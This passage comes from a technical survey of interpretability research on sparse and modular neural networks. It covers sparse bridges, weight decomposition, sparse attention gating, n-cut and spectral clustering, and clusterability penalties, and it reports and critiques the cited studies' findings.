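Comparing this with the sixteenfold reduction that Gao and colleagues reported does not show that sparsity has to be present during training, because the studies differ in several other ways. Each neuron in DeiT-III takes input from 768 channels before pruning, about 230 after 70 per cent pruning, and 77 after 90 per cent. A neuron in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models takes input from only a handful. They also compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well, while the label-trained DeiT-III model fell from 83.7 per cent accuracy to 61.5 per cent after 90 per cent pruning. Finally, recognising a kind of object in photographs may require a larger part of a network than choosing between two endings for a line of code.

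A fair test would compare a dense network made sparse with one trained to be sparse from the start, using the same number of nonzero weights in each and extracting circuits for the same tasks. A 2026 method for splitting weight matrices, described below, comes closer to this test than pruning does.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues also tried leaving the dense model unchanged and training a sparse model alongside it to match its computations layer by layer. A bridge before each attention step and MLP translates between the two models' activations. Its encoder turns dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest results. Its decoder uses another linear map to turn sparse activations back into dense ones.

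Training combines three kinds of loss. The sparse model has the usual loss for predicting the next token. Each bridge has a loss for translation errors in both directions, measured as squared error relative to the size of the activations. The third kind is the KL divergence between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid runs, in which the text passes through one model up to some layer, crosses a bridge, and continues through the other.

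The hybrid runs matter because a small translation error can still make the model's predictions much worse. If the type of quotation mark accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the dense activations, a bridge could lose that information and still reproduce the other 99 per cent. But a hybrid run through that bridge would often close strings with the wrong mark, which would raise the loss.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model. Because the decoder is linear, this is simple. If $d_j$ is the decoder's output direction for channel *j*, raising the channel by δ adds $\delta d_j$ to the dense activations. Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model:

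- In the first, the prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote and moved it towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.
- In the second, the prompt ended in `return True`, which a new line should follow. A channel in the sparse model was strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. Moving the channel towards its value for `while True` made a colon more likely in the dense model, though the effect was weaker.

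The circuit belongs to the sparse model, so an analyst who reads it is studying a substitute for the original. The steering experiments are some evidence that the original represents the same information, because its later layers responded as expected to the translated change. They don't show that its earlier layers computed the type of quote by the same steps. Gao and colleagues also chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

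### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues, in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), proposed rewriting the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix *W* by the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, in which many entries are zero. For a row of input activations *h*,

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i z_i B_i, \qquad z_i = hA_i$$

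where $A_i$ is a column of *A* and $B_i$ a row of *B*. Each $z_i$ is the activation of a new unit between the inputs and the outputs. This bottleneck unit reads from the inputs where $A_i$ is nonzero and writes to the outputs where $B_i$ is nonzero, and it becomes a node that an analyst can ablate.

Replacing a dense weight matrix with a product of sparse matrices can work where removing weights would not, because that product can be dense. For example, if a layer has four inputs, four outputs and all 16 weights equal to 1, one bottleneck unit can sum the inputs and pass the result to every output. This gives the same outputs with eight edges, whereas deleting eight of the original weights would change them.

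Yan and colleagues fix the total number of nonzero entries and look for the *A* and *B* that best reproduce the layer's outputs on a sample of text. They adjust one matrix while holding the other fixed, then swap. As with Wanda, using real activations prioritises the inputs that the network actually receives. They also tried a version that uses no text and compares *AB* with *W* directly. With 75 per cent fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, *AB* differed from *W* by 37 per cent of *W*'s overall size in this version and by 42 per cent in the version that used text, but the version that used text predicted text better. So a model's weights can change quite a lot even when its behaviour hardly changes.

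The researchers first replaced a single MLP matrix with a sparse decomposition in GPT-2 Small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They compared it with other replacements that gave nearly the same loss, including transcoders, which have few active units and are trained to substitute for an MLP. On tasks such as choosing a pronoun of the right gender, sparse decomposition gave circuits with fewer edges and needed less than 1 per cent as much data. It also needed fewer edges than two dense factorisations, which reproduce the matrix exactly but contain no zeros. That comparison partly shares the problem with counting weights, because every unit in a dense factorisation has an edge to every input and output by construction.

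They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 32 per cent as many nonzero weights. The errors from different layers added up, and the loss rose to 3.90. Finetuning the nonzero values brought it down to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model they trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Decomposition and finetuning together took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse-trained model, although the first figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2.

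Circuits in the two models had broadly similar numbers of edges on two of the four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits failed the test of necessity, while the decomposed model's circuits passed. This suggests that a network can be made sparse after training without a large penalty. But both models were hundreds of times denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest ones, and the sparse-trained model lacked the mild activation sparsity that had helped in their work. The comparison therefore doesn't show that decomposition would do as well when only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

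If only one matrix is replaced, the model being explained is the original with an approximation in one place, but if all of them are replaced and finetuned, it is a substitute that started from the original. Yan and colleagues score circuits against the replacement in both cases, so a high score does not show that the original works the same way. They also warn that bottleneck units can interact and may not each have a single meaning.

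### Sparse attention and sparse final layers

Attention offers another kind of connection to remove: the links between positions in the text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, finetuned language models to use as few of these links as possible. The weights themselves stay dense. Ordinary attention gives every available position at least a tiny share, so the researchers added a gate $g_{ij}$ to each link from position *j* to position *i*. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the query at *i* and the key at *j*:

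$$P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A closed gate removes the link completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided the loss *L* stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) + \lambda\,(L - \tau)$$

summed over all layers, and adjusts λ along the way. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy takes priority. The researchers therefore choose how much performance to give up instead of how many links to keep.

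Both models finished within 0.01 of their target loss. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose original loss was 2.25. Only 0.22 per cent of the links remained in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo. In GPT-2, this leaves an average of fewer than ten links per head for a text of 64 tokens.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer. The finetuned models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the remaining heads clearly attended a fixed distance back. The reductions quoted are best cases, and the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, whose internal computations are still dense. The researchers tried both zero and mean ablation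 for each model and reported whichever gave smaller circuits, a practice to be wary of for the reasons given in the previous section.

The model being explained is again a substitute, finetuned from the original and almost as good at predicting text. Barez and colleagues list the need for this finetuning as the method's main limitation. It is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to understand the original model, because a network that used many heads for a task and now uses a few may have learned to do the task differently. An added loss keeps the finetuned model's predictions close to the original's but does not ensure that it computes them in the same way.

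A much smaller change, which Gao and colleagues credit to Wong and colleagues (2021), is to make only the final layer sparse. In a classifier, the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units before it. If only ten of a class's weights are nonzero, an analyst can list everything that counts for or against that class. The earlier layers can stay unchanged, so the listed units belong to the original model, but the weights that combine them are replaced. The list is informative only if its units have clear meanings, and the computation that produces those units is as dense as before.

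## What modularity means, and how it is measured

Modularity describes how a network's connections are arranged, not how many there are. Even a network with few connections can be hard to separate into parts if those connections link everything to everything else. A network has structural modularity if its units divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if different, largely independent parts of it perform different functions. An analyst can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but needs functional modularity to study one function at a time.

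A network can be sparse without being modular, or modular without being sparse. If each of 100 units is connected to four others at random, only about 4 per cent of the possible edges exist, but any division into large groups cuts many of them. Suppose instead that the units form two groups of 50, with weights of 1 inside each group and 0.001 between the groups. The network is then completely dense, because every weight is nonzero, yet only about 0.1 per cent of the weight attached to each unit leads out of its group.

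A network can also have structural modularity without functional modularity, or the reverse. Two groups with no connection between them might perform the same function. And a network can keep two functions separate without any groups in its weights. Suppose it receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has two hidden units with activations *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Half the sum of the activations gives *x*, and half their difference gives *y*. The network therefore keeps the two numbers separate, even though every unit and every hidden weight serves both.

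### The normalised cut

To measure structural modularity, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which the strength of each edge is the absolute value of its weight. They then score any division of the nodes into *k* groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

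Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges leaving group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total weight attached to its nodes, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low score means that the network divides into groups with relatively little edge weight between them.

Suppose a graph has four nodes, with an edge of weight 5 between A and B, another of weight 5 between C and D, and one of weight 1 between B and C. The edge weights at A, B, C and D sum to 5, 6, 6 and 5 respectively. If we group A with B and C with D, each group has a total of 11, and only the edge of weight 1 runs between the groups, so the n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11. If we group A with C and B with D, each group still has a total of 11, but all three edges run between the groups. The n-cut is then 11/11 + 11/11 = 2, the highest possible value for two groups.

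Dividing by the total weight stops the score from favouring tiny groups. Suppose a fifth node is connected only to A, by an edge of weight 0.5. Splitting it off cuts less weight than separating AB from CD, but all of the node's weight leaves its group, which adds 1 to the score. The division doesn't help if a small group has no outside connections, because the group then adds zero to the score. This sometimes happened when Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on squared weights, so they retrained those networks until the score was well above zero.

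The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, *k*. Suppose we pick a group at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes, with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by *k* is the probability that this edge leaves the group. In the four-node example, this probability is 1/11 for the good grouping and 1 for the bad one.

### Spectral clustering

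A real network has far too many possible groupings to check. Spectral clustering finds a good one, though not necessarily the best, by giving each node a position in space and grouping nodes that lie close together. Let *A* be the table of edge weights and *D* the diagonal table of each node's total weight. The algorithm looks for lists of numbers *u*, one number per node, that satisfy

$$(D - A)\,u = \lambda D u$$

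and keeps the *k* lists with the smallest λ. These lists are useful because a small λ goes with a small value of $\sum A_{ij}(u_i - u_j)^2$, summed over all edges, relative to the overall size of *u*. Nodes that share a strong edge must therefore have similar numbers.

In the four-node graph, the smallest λ is 0, and its list is (1, 1, 1, 1), which doesn't separate the nodes. The next λ is 1/6, and its list is (6, 5, −5, −6) for A, B, C and D. This places A and B close together at one end and C and D close together at the other. K-means, a standard procedure that groups points around *k* centres, then recovers the good grouping.

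Units in the same layer usually have no direct edges between them, so a group with strong internal connections must span several layers. The method treats positive and negative weights alike, and it counts a strong weight even if it comes from a unit that is almost never active. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and Filan and colleagues mostly used 12. In a check on pruned networks, 4, 7 and 10 groups gave similar results, but with only 2 groups no network divided more cleanly than expected by chance.

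### Why the score needs a shuffled baseline

A network can have a low n-cut by chance. If each of ten input units has one edge to a different, randomly chosen one of ten output units, the graph splits into ten separate pairs, so it has a grouping with an n-cut of 0 even without training. Pruning makes a low n-cut by chance more likely because graphs with few edges are easier to divide. A few very large weights among many small ones have a similar effect.

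Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with copies of itself whose weights they have shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut than all of its copies, the arrangement of its weights must account for the difference.

### Which networks were more clusterable than their shuffles

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Some training runs used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Pruning removed 90 per cent of the weights during a further period of training. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind, with 12 groups and 50 shuffles per network:

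| Network | Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
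| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (larger convolutional), CIFAR-10 photographs | Pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (larger convolutional), CIFAR-10 photographs | Dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the fully connected networks without dropout, pruning lowered the n-cut by 1.14 but also lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies by 0.98. Most of the apparent gain in modularity therefore came from having fewer weights. With dropout, the gap between the networks and their shuffles grew from 0.33 to 0.90. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this study replaced, notes that one might have expected dropout to do the opposite, because it encourages each unit to draw on many others.

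The networks trained with an L1 penalty show that a sparse network need not be modular. Although 90 per cent of their weights were zero, about 84 per cent of the weight attached to a typical group connected it to other groups, much as in an untrained network. Copies with shuffled weights divided into groups far more cleanly. This is probably because the penalty leaves a few large weights, which form separate clumps when shuffled but stay connected in the trained network.

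Even the most modular MNIST networks in the table were far from cleanly divided. Their n-cut of 8.35 means that about 70 per cent of a group's weight led outside it, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. The 2020 paper described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic". That study used 4 groups and 320 shuffles. Of its ten pruned networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles.

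Filan and colleagues also measured six published networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny. For example, ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, while its shuffles averaged 4.19.

The modularity seems to come from learning, not from gradient descent alone. Fully connected networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. All ten networks trained on only 3,000 such images, without dropout, memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. Part of the effect came from which weights pruning had removed, but the networks were still more clusterable than copies that kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the surviving weights.

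It is less clear whether the groups correspond to separate computations. In one experiment, each input showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The task could be done by recognising each digit separately and then combining the results. After pruning, these networks' n-cut was 0.72 below that of their shuffles, compared with 0.11 when both digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit. With pictures of clothing, however, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. Mixing two unrelated datasets did not produce an unusually low n-cut either.

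These results are from 2020 and 2021 and cover only image classifiers, most of them small. Pruning also made the weights of the larger vision transformers in the previous section more modular, but it did not make their circuits smaller.

### Do the clusters do distinct jobs?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the groups directly. They describe an ideal modular network in which every subtask is necessary for the overall task and each group performs a single subtask that no other group performs. If a network is close to this ideal, removing a group should seriously harm the network's performance, and the units in a group should respond to related things. They clustered several image classifiers, split the clusters by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

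More of the groups were highly important than chance would predict, meaning that removing them reduced accuracy more than removing most random groups did. But often only some of the groups were highly important, and in several networks the typical group mattered less than a random one.

Hod and colleagues tested whether the units in a cluster belonged together by constructing an image that activated the whole cluster as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, the clusters responded more strongly to such images than random groups of units did. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, the advantage averaged about 9 per cent when they clustered the weights of the whole network at once. This is fairly weak evidence that the units in a cluster share a distinct subtask. They tend to have strong connections to the same earlier units, so we would expect a single image to activate them together whether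 or not they share one.

The groups did not specialise in particular classes. If one group recognised dogs and another recognised cars, removing either should hurt performance on some classes much more than others. In every network where the researchers measured this, the damage was on average more even across classes than when they removed random groups. This result doesn't rule out specialisation in something else, such as edges or textures, which many classes share. The tests can't identify what a group does, so Hod and colleagues recommend them as a way to find groups worth studying.

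### Masks for subtasks

One can also start from a function and look for the weights that implement it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights, and then train a mask that keeps as few weights as possible while the network still performs one subtask. They mask weights instead of units because two functions can share a unit but use different weights.

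A second test inverts the mask, removing the weights it had kept. If those weights belong only to the first subtask, the network should fail at that subtask and still perform the other. The test works only if the two subtasks use separate weights, because inverting the mask also removes any weights they share.

The researchers looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers (keeping only the last two digits of the result), with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. A feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add even when instructed to multiply. These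 results suggest that the networks specialised to some extent.

To test reuse, the researchers trained networks to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* using separate inputs and outputs. A single adder could compute both sums, but the networks learned addition separately for each. When they removed the weights that a feedforward network used for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94 per cent. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, the accuracies were 2 and 100 per cent.

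Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because an ordinary network has to route information with the same weights that transform it. To share an adder, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same form. The network instead used separate weights for the same function. An analyst who found the two adders might expect them to do different things, and would have to examine both to discover that they don't.

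Masks also revealed weights specific to particular combinations of words. In one task, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The researchers trained a mask on examples where "jump" appeared only alone, while other verbs appeared in combinations. The masked network then did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the original network had learned them. So the network had not handled all verbs with one general rule, and explaining how it translated "walk twice" would not explain how it translated "jump twice".

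In image classifiers, a mask trained without one class left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged but greatly reduced it on the missing class. Csordás and colleagues conclude that each class depends on weights of its own. The drop may overstate this, because training a mask without aeroplanes can lower the loss by removing weights that raise the "aeroplane" score, even if a less drastic mask would have kept some of them. The search for a mask can therefore create part of the separation it is used to measure, as can the search for a circuit.

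### How separate must two modules be?

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman built structural modularity into small networks and tested whether functional modularity followed. Each network had two modules of 25 units with dense connections inside them. They varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed.

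In the main experiment, each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. One bit in each direction was enough, because each module could classify its own digit and send the other module only whether it was odd or even.

Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a score called *Q*. It is the share of edges inside the groups minus the share expected if the edges ran at random but every node kept its number of edges. For two groups of equal size, the expected share is one half, so *Q* cannot exceed 0.5. In the four-node example, *Q* is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. For these networks it is

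$$Q = \frac12 \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) looks for functional modules by applying the same score to similarities between units instead of the connections between them.

One measure of specialisation was how accurately a separate small network could predict each digit from a module's activations. Suppose it predicts the module's own digit with 91 per cent accuracy and the other module's digit with 82 per cent. Corrected for guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The specialisation is the difference, 0.1, on a scale where 1 is complete specialisation. The other two measures used ablation and correlations between activations.

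All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when *Q* was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as *Q* neared its maximum. At *p* = 0.1, for example, *Q* is 0.41, but the modules still have about 62 connections in each direction to carry one bit. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), an earlier version of the study with 100 units per module, two of the three measures began to rise only when *Q* passed 0.49, where fewer than 1 in 100 of the possible connections between the modules existed.

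A module can score low on specialisation in these tests even if it recognises only one digit. If the other module recognises the second digit and sends its answer across, the first module then contains both answers, and its score falls. In a later experiment, specialisation did drop as soon as the modules communicated over many connections. The modules may therefore have divided the work more cleanly than their scores indicate, but an analyst still couldn't treat such a module as containing information about only one digit.

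Modules also specialised more when they had fewer units, and less when both received both digits or when one digit helped to predict the other. With shared inputs, specialisation appeared mainly when a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

Béna and Goodman conclude that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation. Their networks are tiny, and they acknowledge that *Q* may not be the best measure. They also imposed the groups before training. The clusters that Filan and colleagues measured emerged during training, so they might be more likely to reflect what the network does, but Hod and colleagues' results give only limited support to this idea.

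### From separate weights to separate functions

Suppose clustering finds two groups in a network's weights, and we want to claim that one handles shape and the other colour. Removing the shape group should damage shape judgements and leave colour judgements almost intact, and removing the colour group should do the reverse. We need both results because, if shape is the harder task, removing almost anything might damage shape judgements more. Each effect should also be larger than that of removing random groups of the same size from the same layers.

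As a further check, we can train one subtask mask for shape and another for colour. Each should keep weights mainly from the matching group. Béna and Goodman (2021) used a measure of this kind and confirmed that masks performed much better in trained networks than in random ones. The results should also hold on new inputs and with different replacement values, since masks and ablations can mislead here in the same ways as for circuits.

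These tests would show that the groups have different jobs, but not that an analyst can study one without the other. We also need to know what passes between them. In the two-digit task, we could replace everything the first module sends to the second with a single signal for "odd" or "even", and check whether the network's answers stay the same. If they do, the analyst can explain how the second module works without knowing how the first recognises its digit.

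## Training networks to form modules

Filan and colleagues mostly looked for groups that ordinary training had produced, while Béna and Goodman built the groups into their networks. An intermediate approach keeps an ordinary architecture, in which any unit can connect to any unit in the next layer, and changes the loss or the starting weights so that training favours modules. The researcher may fix the number of modules but does not decide what each one will do.

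### A penalty on the n-cut

Filan and colleagues tried both changes. They added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss, to lower the n-cut, which measures how much of each group's connection weight goes to other groups. The n-cut is awkward to minimise directly because the best division into groups can change suddenly as the weights change, so the regulariser penalises the values of λ from spectral clustering instead. The sum of the *k* smallest values never exceeds the n-cut of any division into *k* groups, and it usually changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it.

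In the four-node graph from the previous section, the two smallest values of λ are 0 and 1/6. Their sum is about 0.167, slightly below the n-cut of the best division, 0.182. If training reduces the weight of the edge between the two groups from 1 to 0.9, the sum falls to 0.153 and the n-cut to 0.165.

Like the n-cut, the penalty could be lowered by disconnecting a few barely used units, without making the network's main computation any more modular.

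### Starting with a division

Filan and colleagues' other method, clusterable initialisation, changes only the starting weights. Before ordinary training begins, it randomly assigns units to groups and makes the weights between groups smaller than those within them.

If a network starts with strong connections within groups of units and weak ones between groups, this division can last through training because stronger connections also change faster. Suppose an input *x* reaches an output through one hidden unit, with weights *a* and *b*, so the path contributes *abx*. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are 1 on a path inside a group and 0.1 on a path between groups, one training step might raise them to 1.1 and 0.11. The first path's contribution then grows by 0.21*x* and the second's by only 0.0021*x*. By the time the paths inside the groups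 have learned the task, little error may remain to strengthen the others.

But the loss has no term that preserves the division between groups. If the task requires information from both groups, the error will persist until some of the weights between them grow. Adam and AdamW also reduce the head start of weights within groups, because they divide each weight's update by the typical size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move almost as fast as one with large gradients. A regulariser, by contrast, penalises the connections between groups throughout training.

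Filan and colleagues found that their methods made fully connected networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. The regulariser directly lowers a close substitute for the n-cut, so a better n-cut score shows only that the regulariser worked. Later experiments examined whether the groups have separate functions.

### Penalising the weight between clusters

Golechha and several co-authors developed a simpler penalty, first in a short paper in 2024 and then in a longer one that reversed part of its conclusion. The longer paper, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divides the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into *k* clusters and defines clusterability as the share of squared weight that lies inside them:

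$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Take a matrix with four inputs and four outputs in two clusters, with weights of 1 inside the clusters and 0.5 between them:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \frac{8 \times 1^2}{8 \times 1^2 + 8 \times 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

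If all 16 weights were equal, *C* would be 0.5. In general, *k* equal clusters chosen at random give a *C* of about 1/*k*. The earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), did not square the weights, which would give 8/12, or about 0.67, for the same matrix. Squaring penalises large weights between clusters more heavily, but small ones can then have little effect on *C* even when there are many of them.

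Training subtracts λ*C* from the usual loss, where λ sets how much modularity counts against performance. If *T* is the total squared weight in the matrix, the slope of *C* with respect to a weight *w* is

$$\frac{2w(1-C)}{T}\ \text{ inside a cluster}, \qquad -\frac{2wC}{T}\ \text{ between clusters}$$

In the example, *T* is 10, so the slopes are 0.04 and −0.08. Training therefore strengthens the weights inside clusters and weakens those between them. As with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the weakened weights rarely reach zero.

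Golechha and colleagues first tried to find clusters in an existing network. They applied a form of spectral clustering to the weights and, in another version, to the similarity of the weights' gradients during training. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, two clusters reached a *C* of only about 0.6. Gradient-based clusters gave slightly better starting points for modular training, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. The researchers therefore divided each layer into equal blocks (usually four) of neighbouring units. This does no harm in an untrained network, because the hidden units are interchangeable, but a pretrained network may already have some structure that arbitrary blocks will cut across.

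Even so, finetuning made a pretrained network score highly. These are the values of *C* for Pythia-70m, the small language model mentioned earlier:

| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before finetuning | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Clusters can still communicate a good deal even at a clusterability score (*C*) of 0.97. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. If all of these had one size and all the connections inside clusters had another, then at this score each connection between clusters would be about a tenth as strong as one inside. Together, the connections between clusters would hold about a quarter of the total absolute weight. Béna and Goodman found that specialisation rose sharply only when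 almost no connections remained between modules, so high clusterability alone gives little reason to expect specialisation.

### Smaller circuits in an image classifier

To test whether modular training helps with finding circuits, Golechha and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They pruned weights from the network for as long as its performance on the class held up, then compared the fraction that remained with the fraction in a network trained without the penalty. The ordinary network's circuits had 33 to 90 per cent more parameters, depending on the class, with an average of 61 per cent. On MNIST they were larger for every digit, by 8 to 68 per cent.

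The penalty weakens connections and so may leave fewer useful weights for the circuits to include, but Golechha and colleagues argue that this alone does not explain why the circuits shrank. By their count, only 1,024 of the classifier's 271,424 parameters (less than 0.4 per cent) connect different clusters, which they consider too few to account for the difference.

That comparison uses the wrong total, because the circuits are tiny as well. In Golechha and colleagues' 2024 chart, each CIFAR-10 circuit contains at most about 1 per cent of the network, or roughly 2,700 parameters, so losing even a few hundred connections between clusters could account for much of the reduction. The count also looks too low, because dividing a 64-by-64 matrix into four equal clusters leaves 1,024 connections inside the clusters and 3,072 between them. A better control would remove the same number of weights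 from an ordinary network without regard to clusters and compare circuit sizes.

The smaller circuits may still be useful to an analyst, whatever made them smaller. But they come from small image classifiers, because removing edges one at a time took too much computation in the larger models. This kind of pruning also tests only whether a circuit is sufficient, so the circuits could have the faults that Drori found in sparse transformers.

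### No more specialised than arbitrary blocks

The 2024 paper also reported that the clusters specialised in different classes. The researchers used zero ablation to test whether each cluster was sufficient or necessary for each class. In the modular CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. Another could recognise ships on its own and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest this cluster might respond to pointed fronts, such as noses and beaks, though they did not test this.

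The longer paper added the missing control, a network trained without the penalty and divided into the same kind of arbitrary blocks. Those blocks also specialised in particular classes. This supports the later reading that modular training made the circuits smaller but did not make the clusters more specialised by class. Blocks of an ordinary network can differ in this way by chance. If a class depends on only a few strong units, some blocks will contain more of them than others, and ablating those blocks will do more damage.

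Like Hod and colleagues' results, this doesn't rule out specialisation in something other than classes. Golechha and colleagues accept that they may have looked at the wrong level of detail and suggest searching for subtasks automatically instead of choosing them beforehand.

The evidence of specialisation is no better in the language models. The researchers finetuned Gemma-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions sorted by topic. Hardly any cluster specialised in a topic, with or without the penalty. For GPT-2 Small, the paper interprets one chart in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, for most examples, only one or two of the modular model's four clusters can find the solution alone, but according to an appendix, three can. Until this is resolved, the result isn't evidence for or against specialisation.

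Some of these tests on GPT-2 and Pythia also ablated clusters in a single layer and left the rest of the model intact. The residual stream carries information past that layer, so the model may get an example right with all but one of the layer's clusters ablated because the layer had little effect on the answer. The test would then overstate what the remaining cluster can do.

An ordinary small transformer trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113 learns to do this using sines and cosines. A transformer trained to be modular also solved the task. It reached complete clusterability, and its number embeddings had a very similar pattern of sines and cosines. Golechha and colleagues take this to mean that it learned the same algorithm. If so, the penalty rearranged the connections without changing the method, which is useful to an analyst who wants modular training to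 clarify a computation, not replace it.

### How much a cluster can hide

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect simpler modules. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*, roughly as $e^{cn}$, where *c* depends on how much overlap is allowed. If a layer consists of *k* separate clusters and each feature must fit inside one of them, the number falls to about

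$$k\,e^{cn/k}$$

With 64 units, four clusters and *c* set at 0.1 for illustration, the number of possibilities an analyst would have to consider when searching for features drops from about 600 to 20.

The argument holds only if the clusters stay separate across several layers. If the layer before the modular one is dense, every cluster can receive information about every feature. If the layer after it is also dense, it can respond to a direction that spans all four clusters. A feature can then be spread across the clusters even though no weight in the modular matrix connects them. Golechha and colleagues explain how to build deeper modules by matching the output clusters of one matrix to the input clusters of the next, but they define and apply their measure one matrix at a time. In a transformer, the attention steps and the residual stream can also carry information between clusters.

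### Performance after modular training

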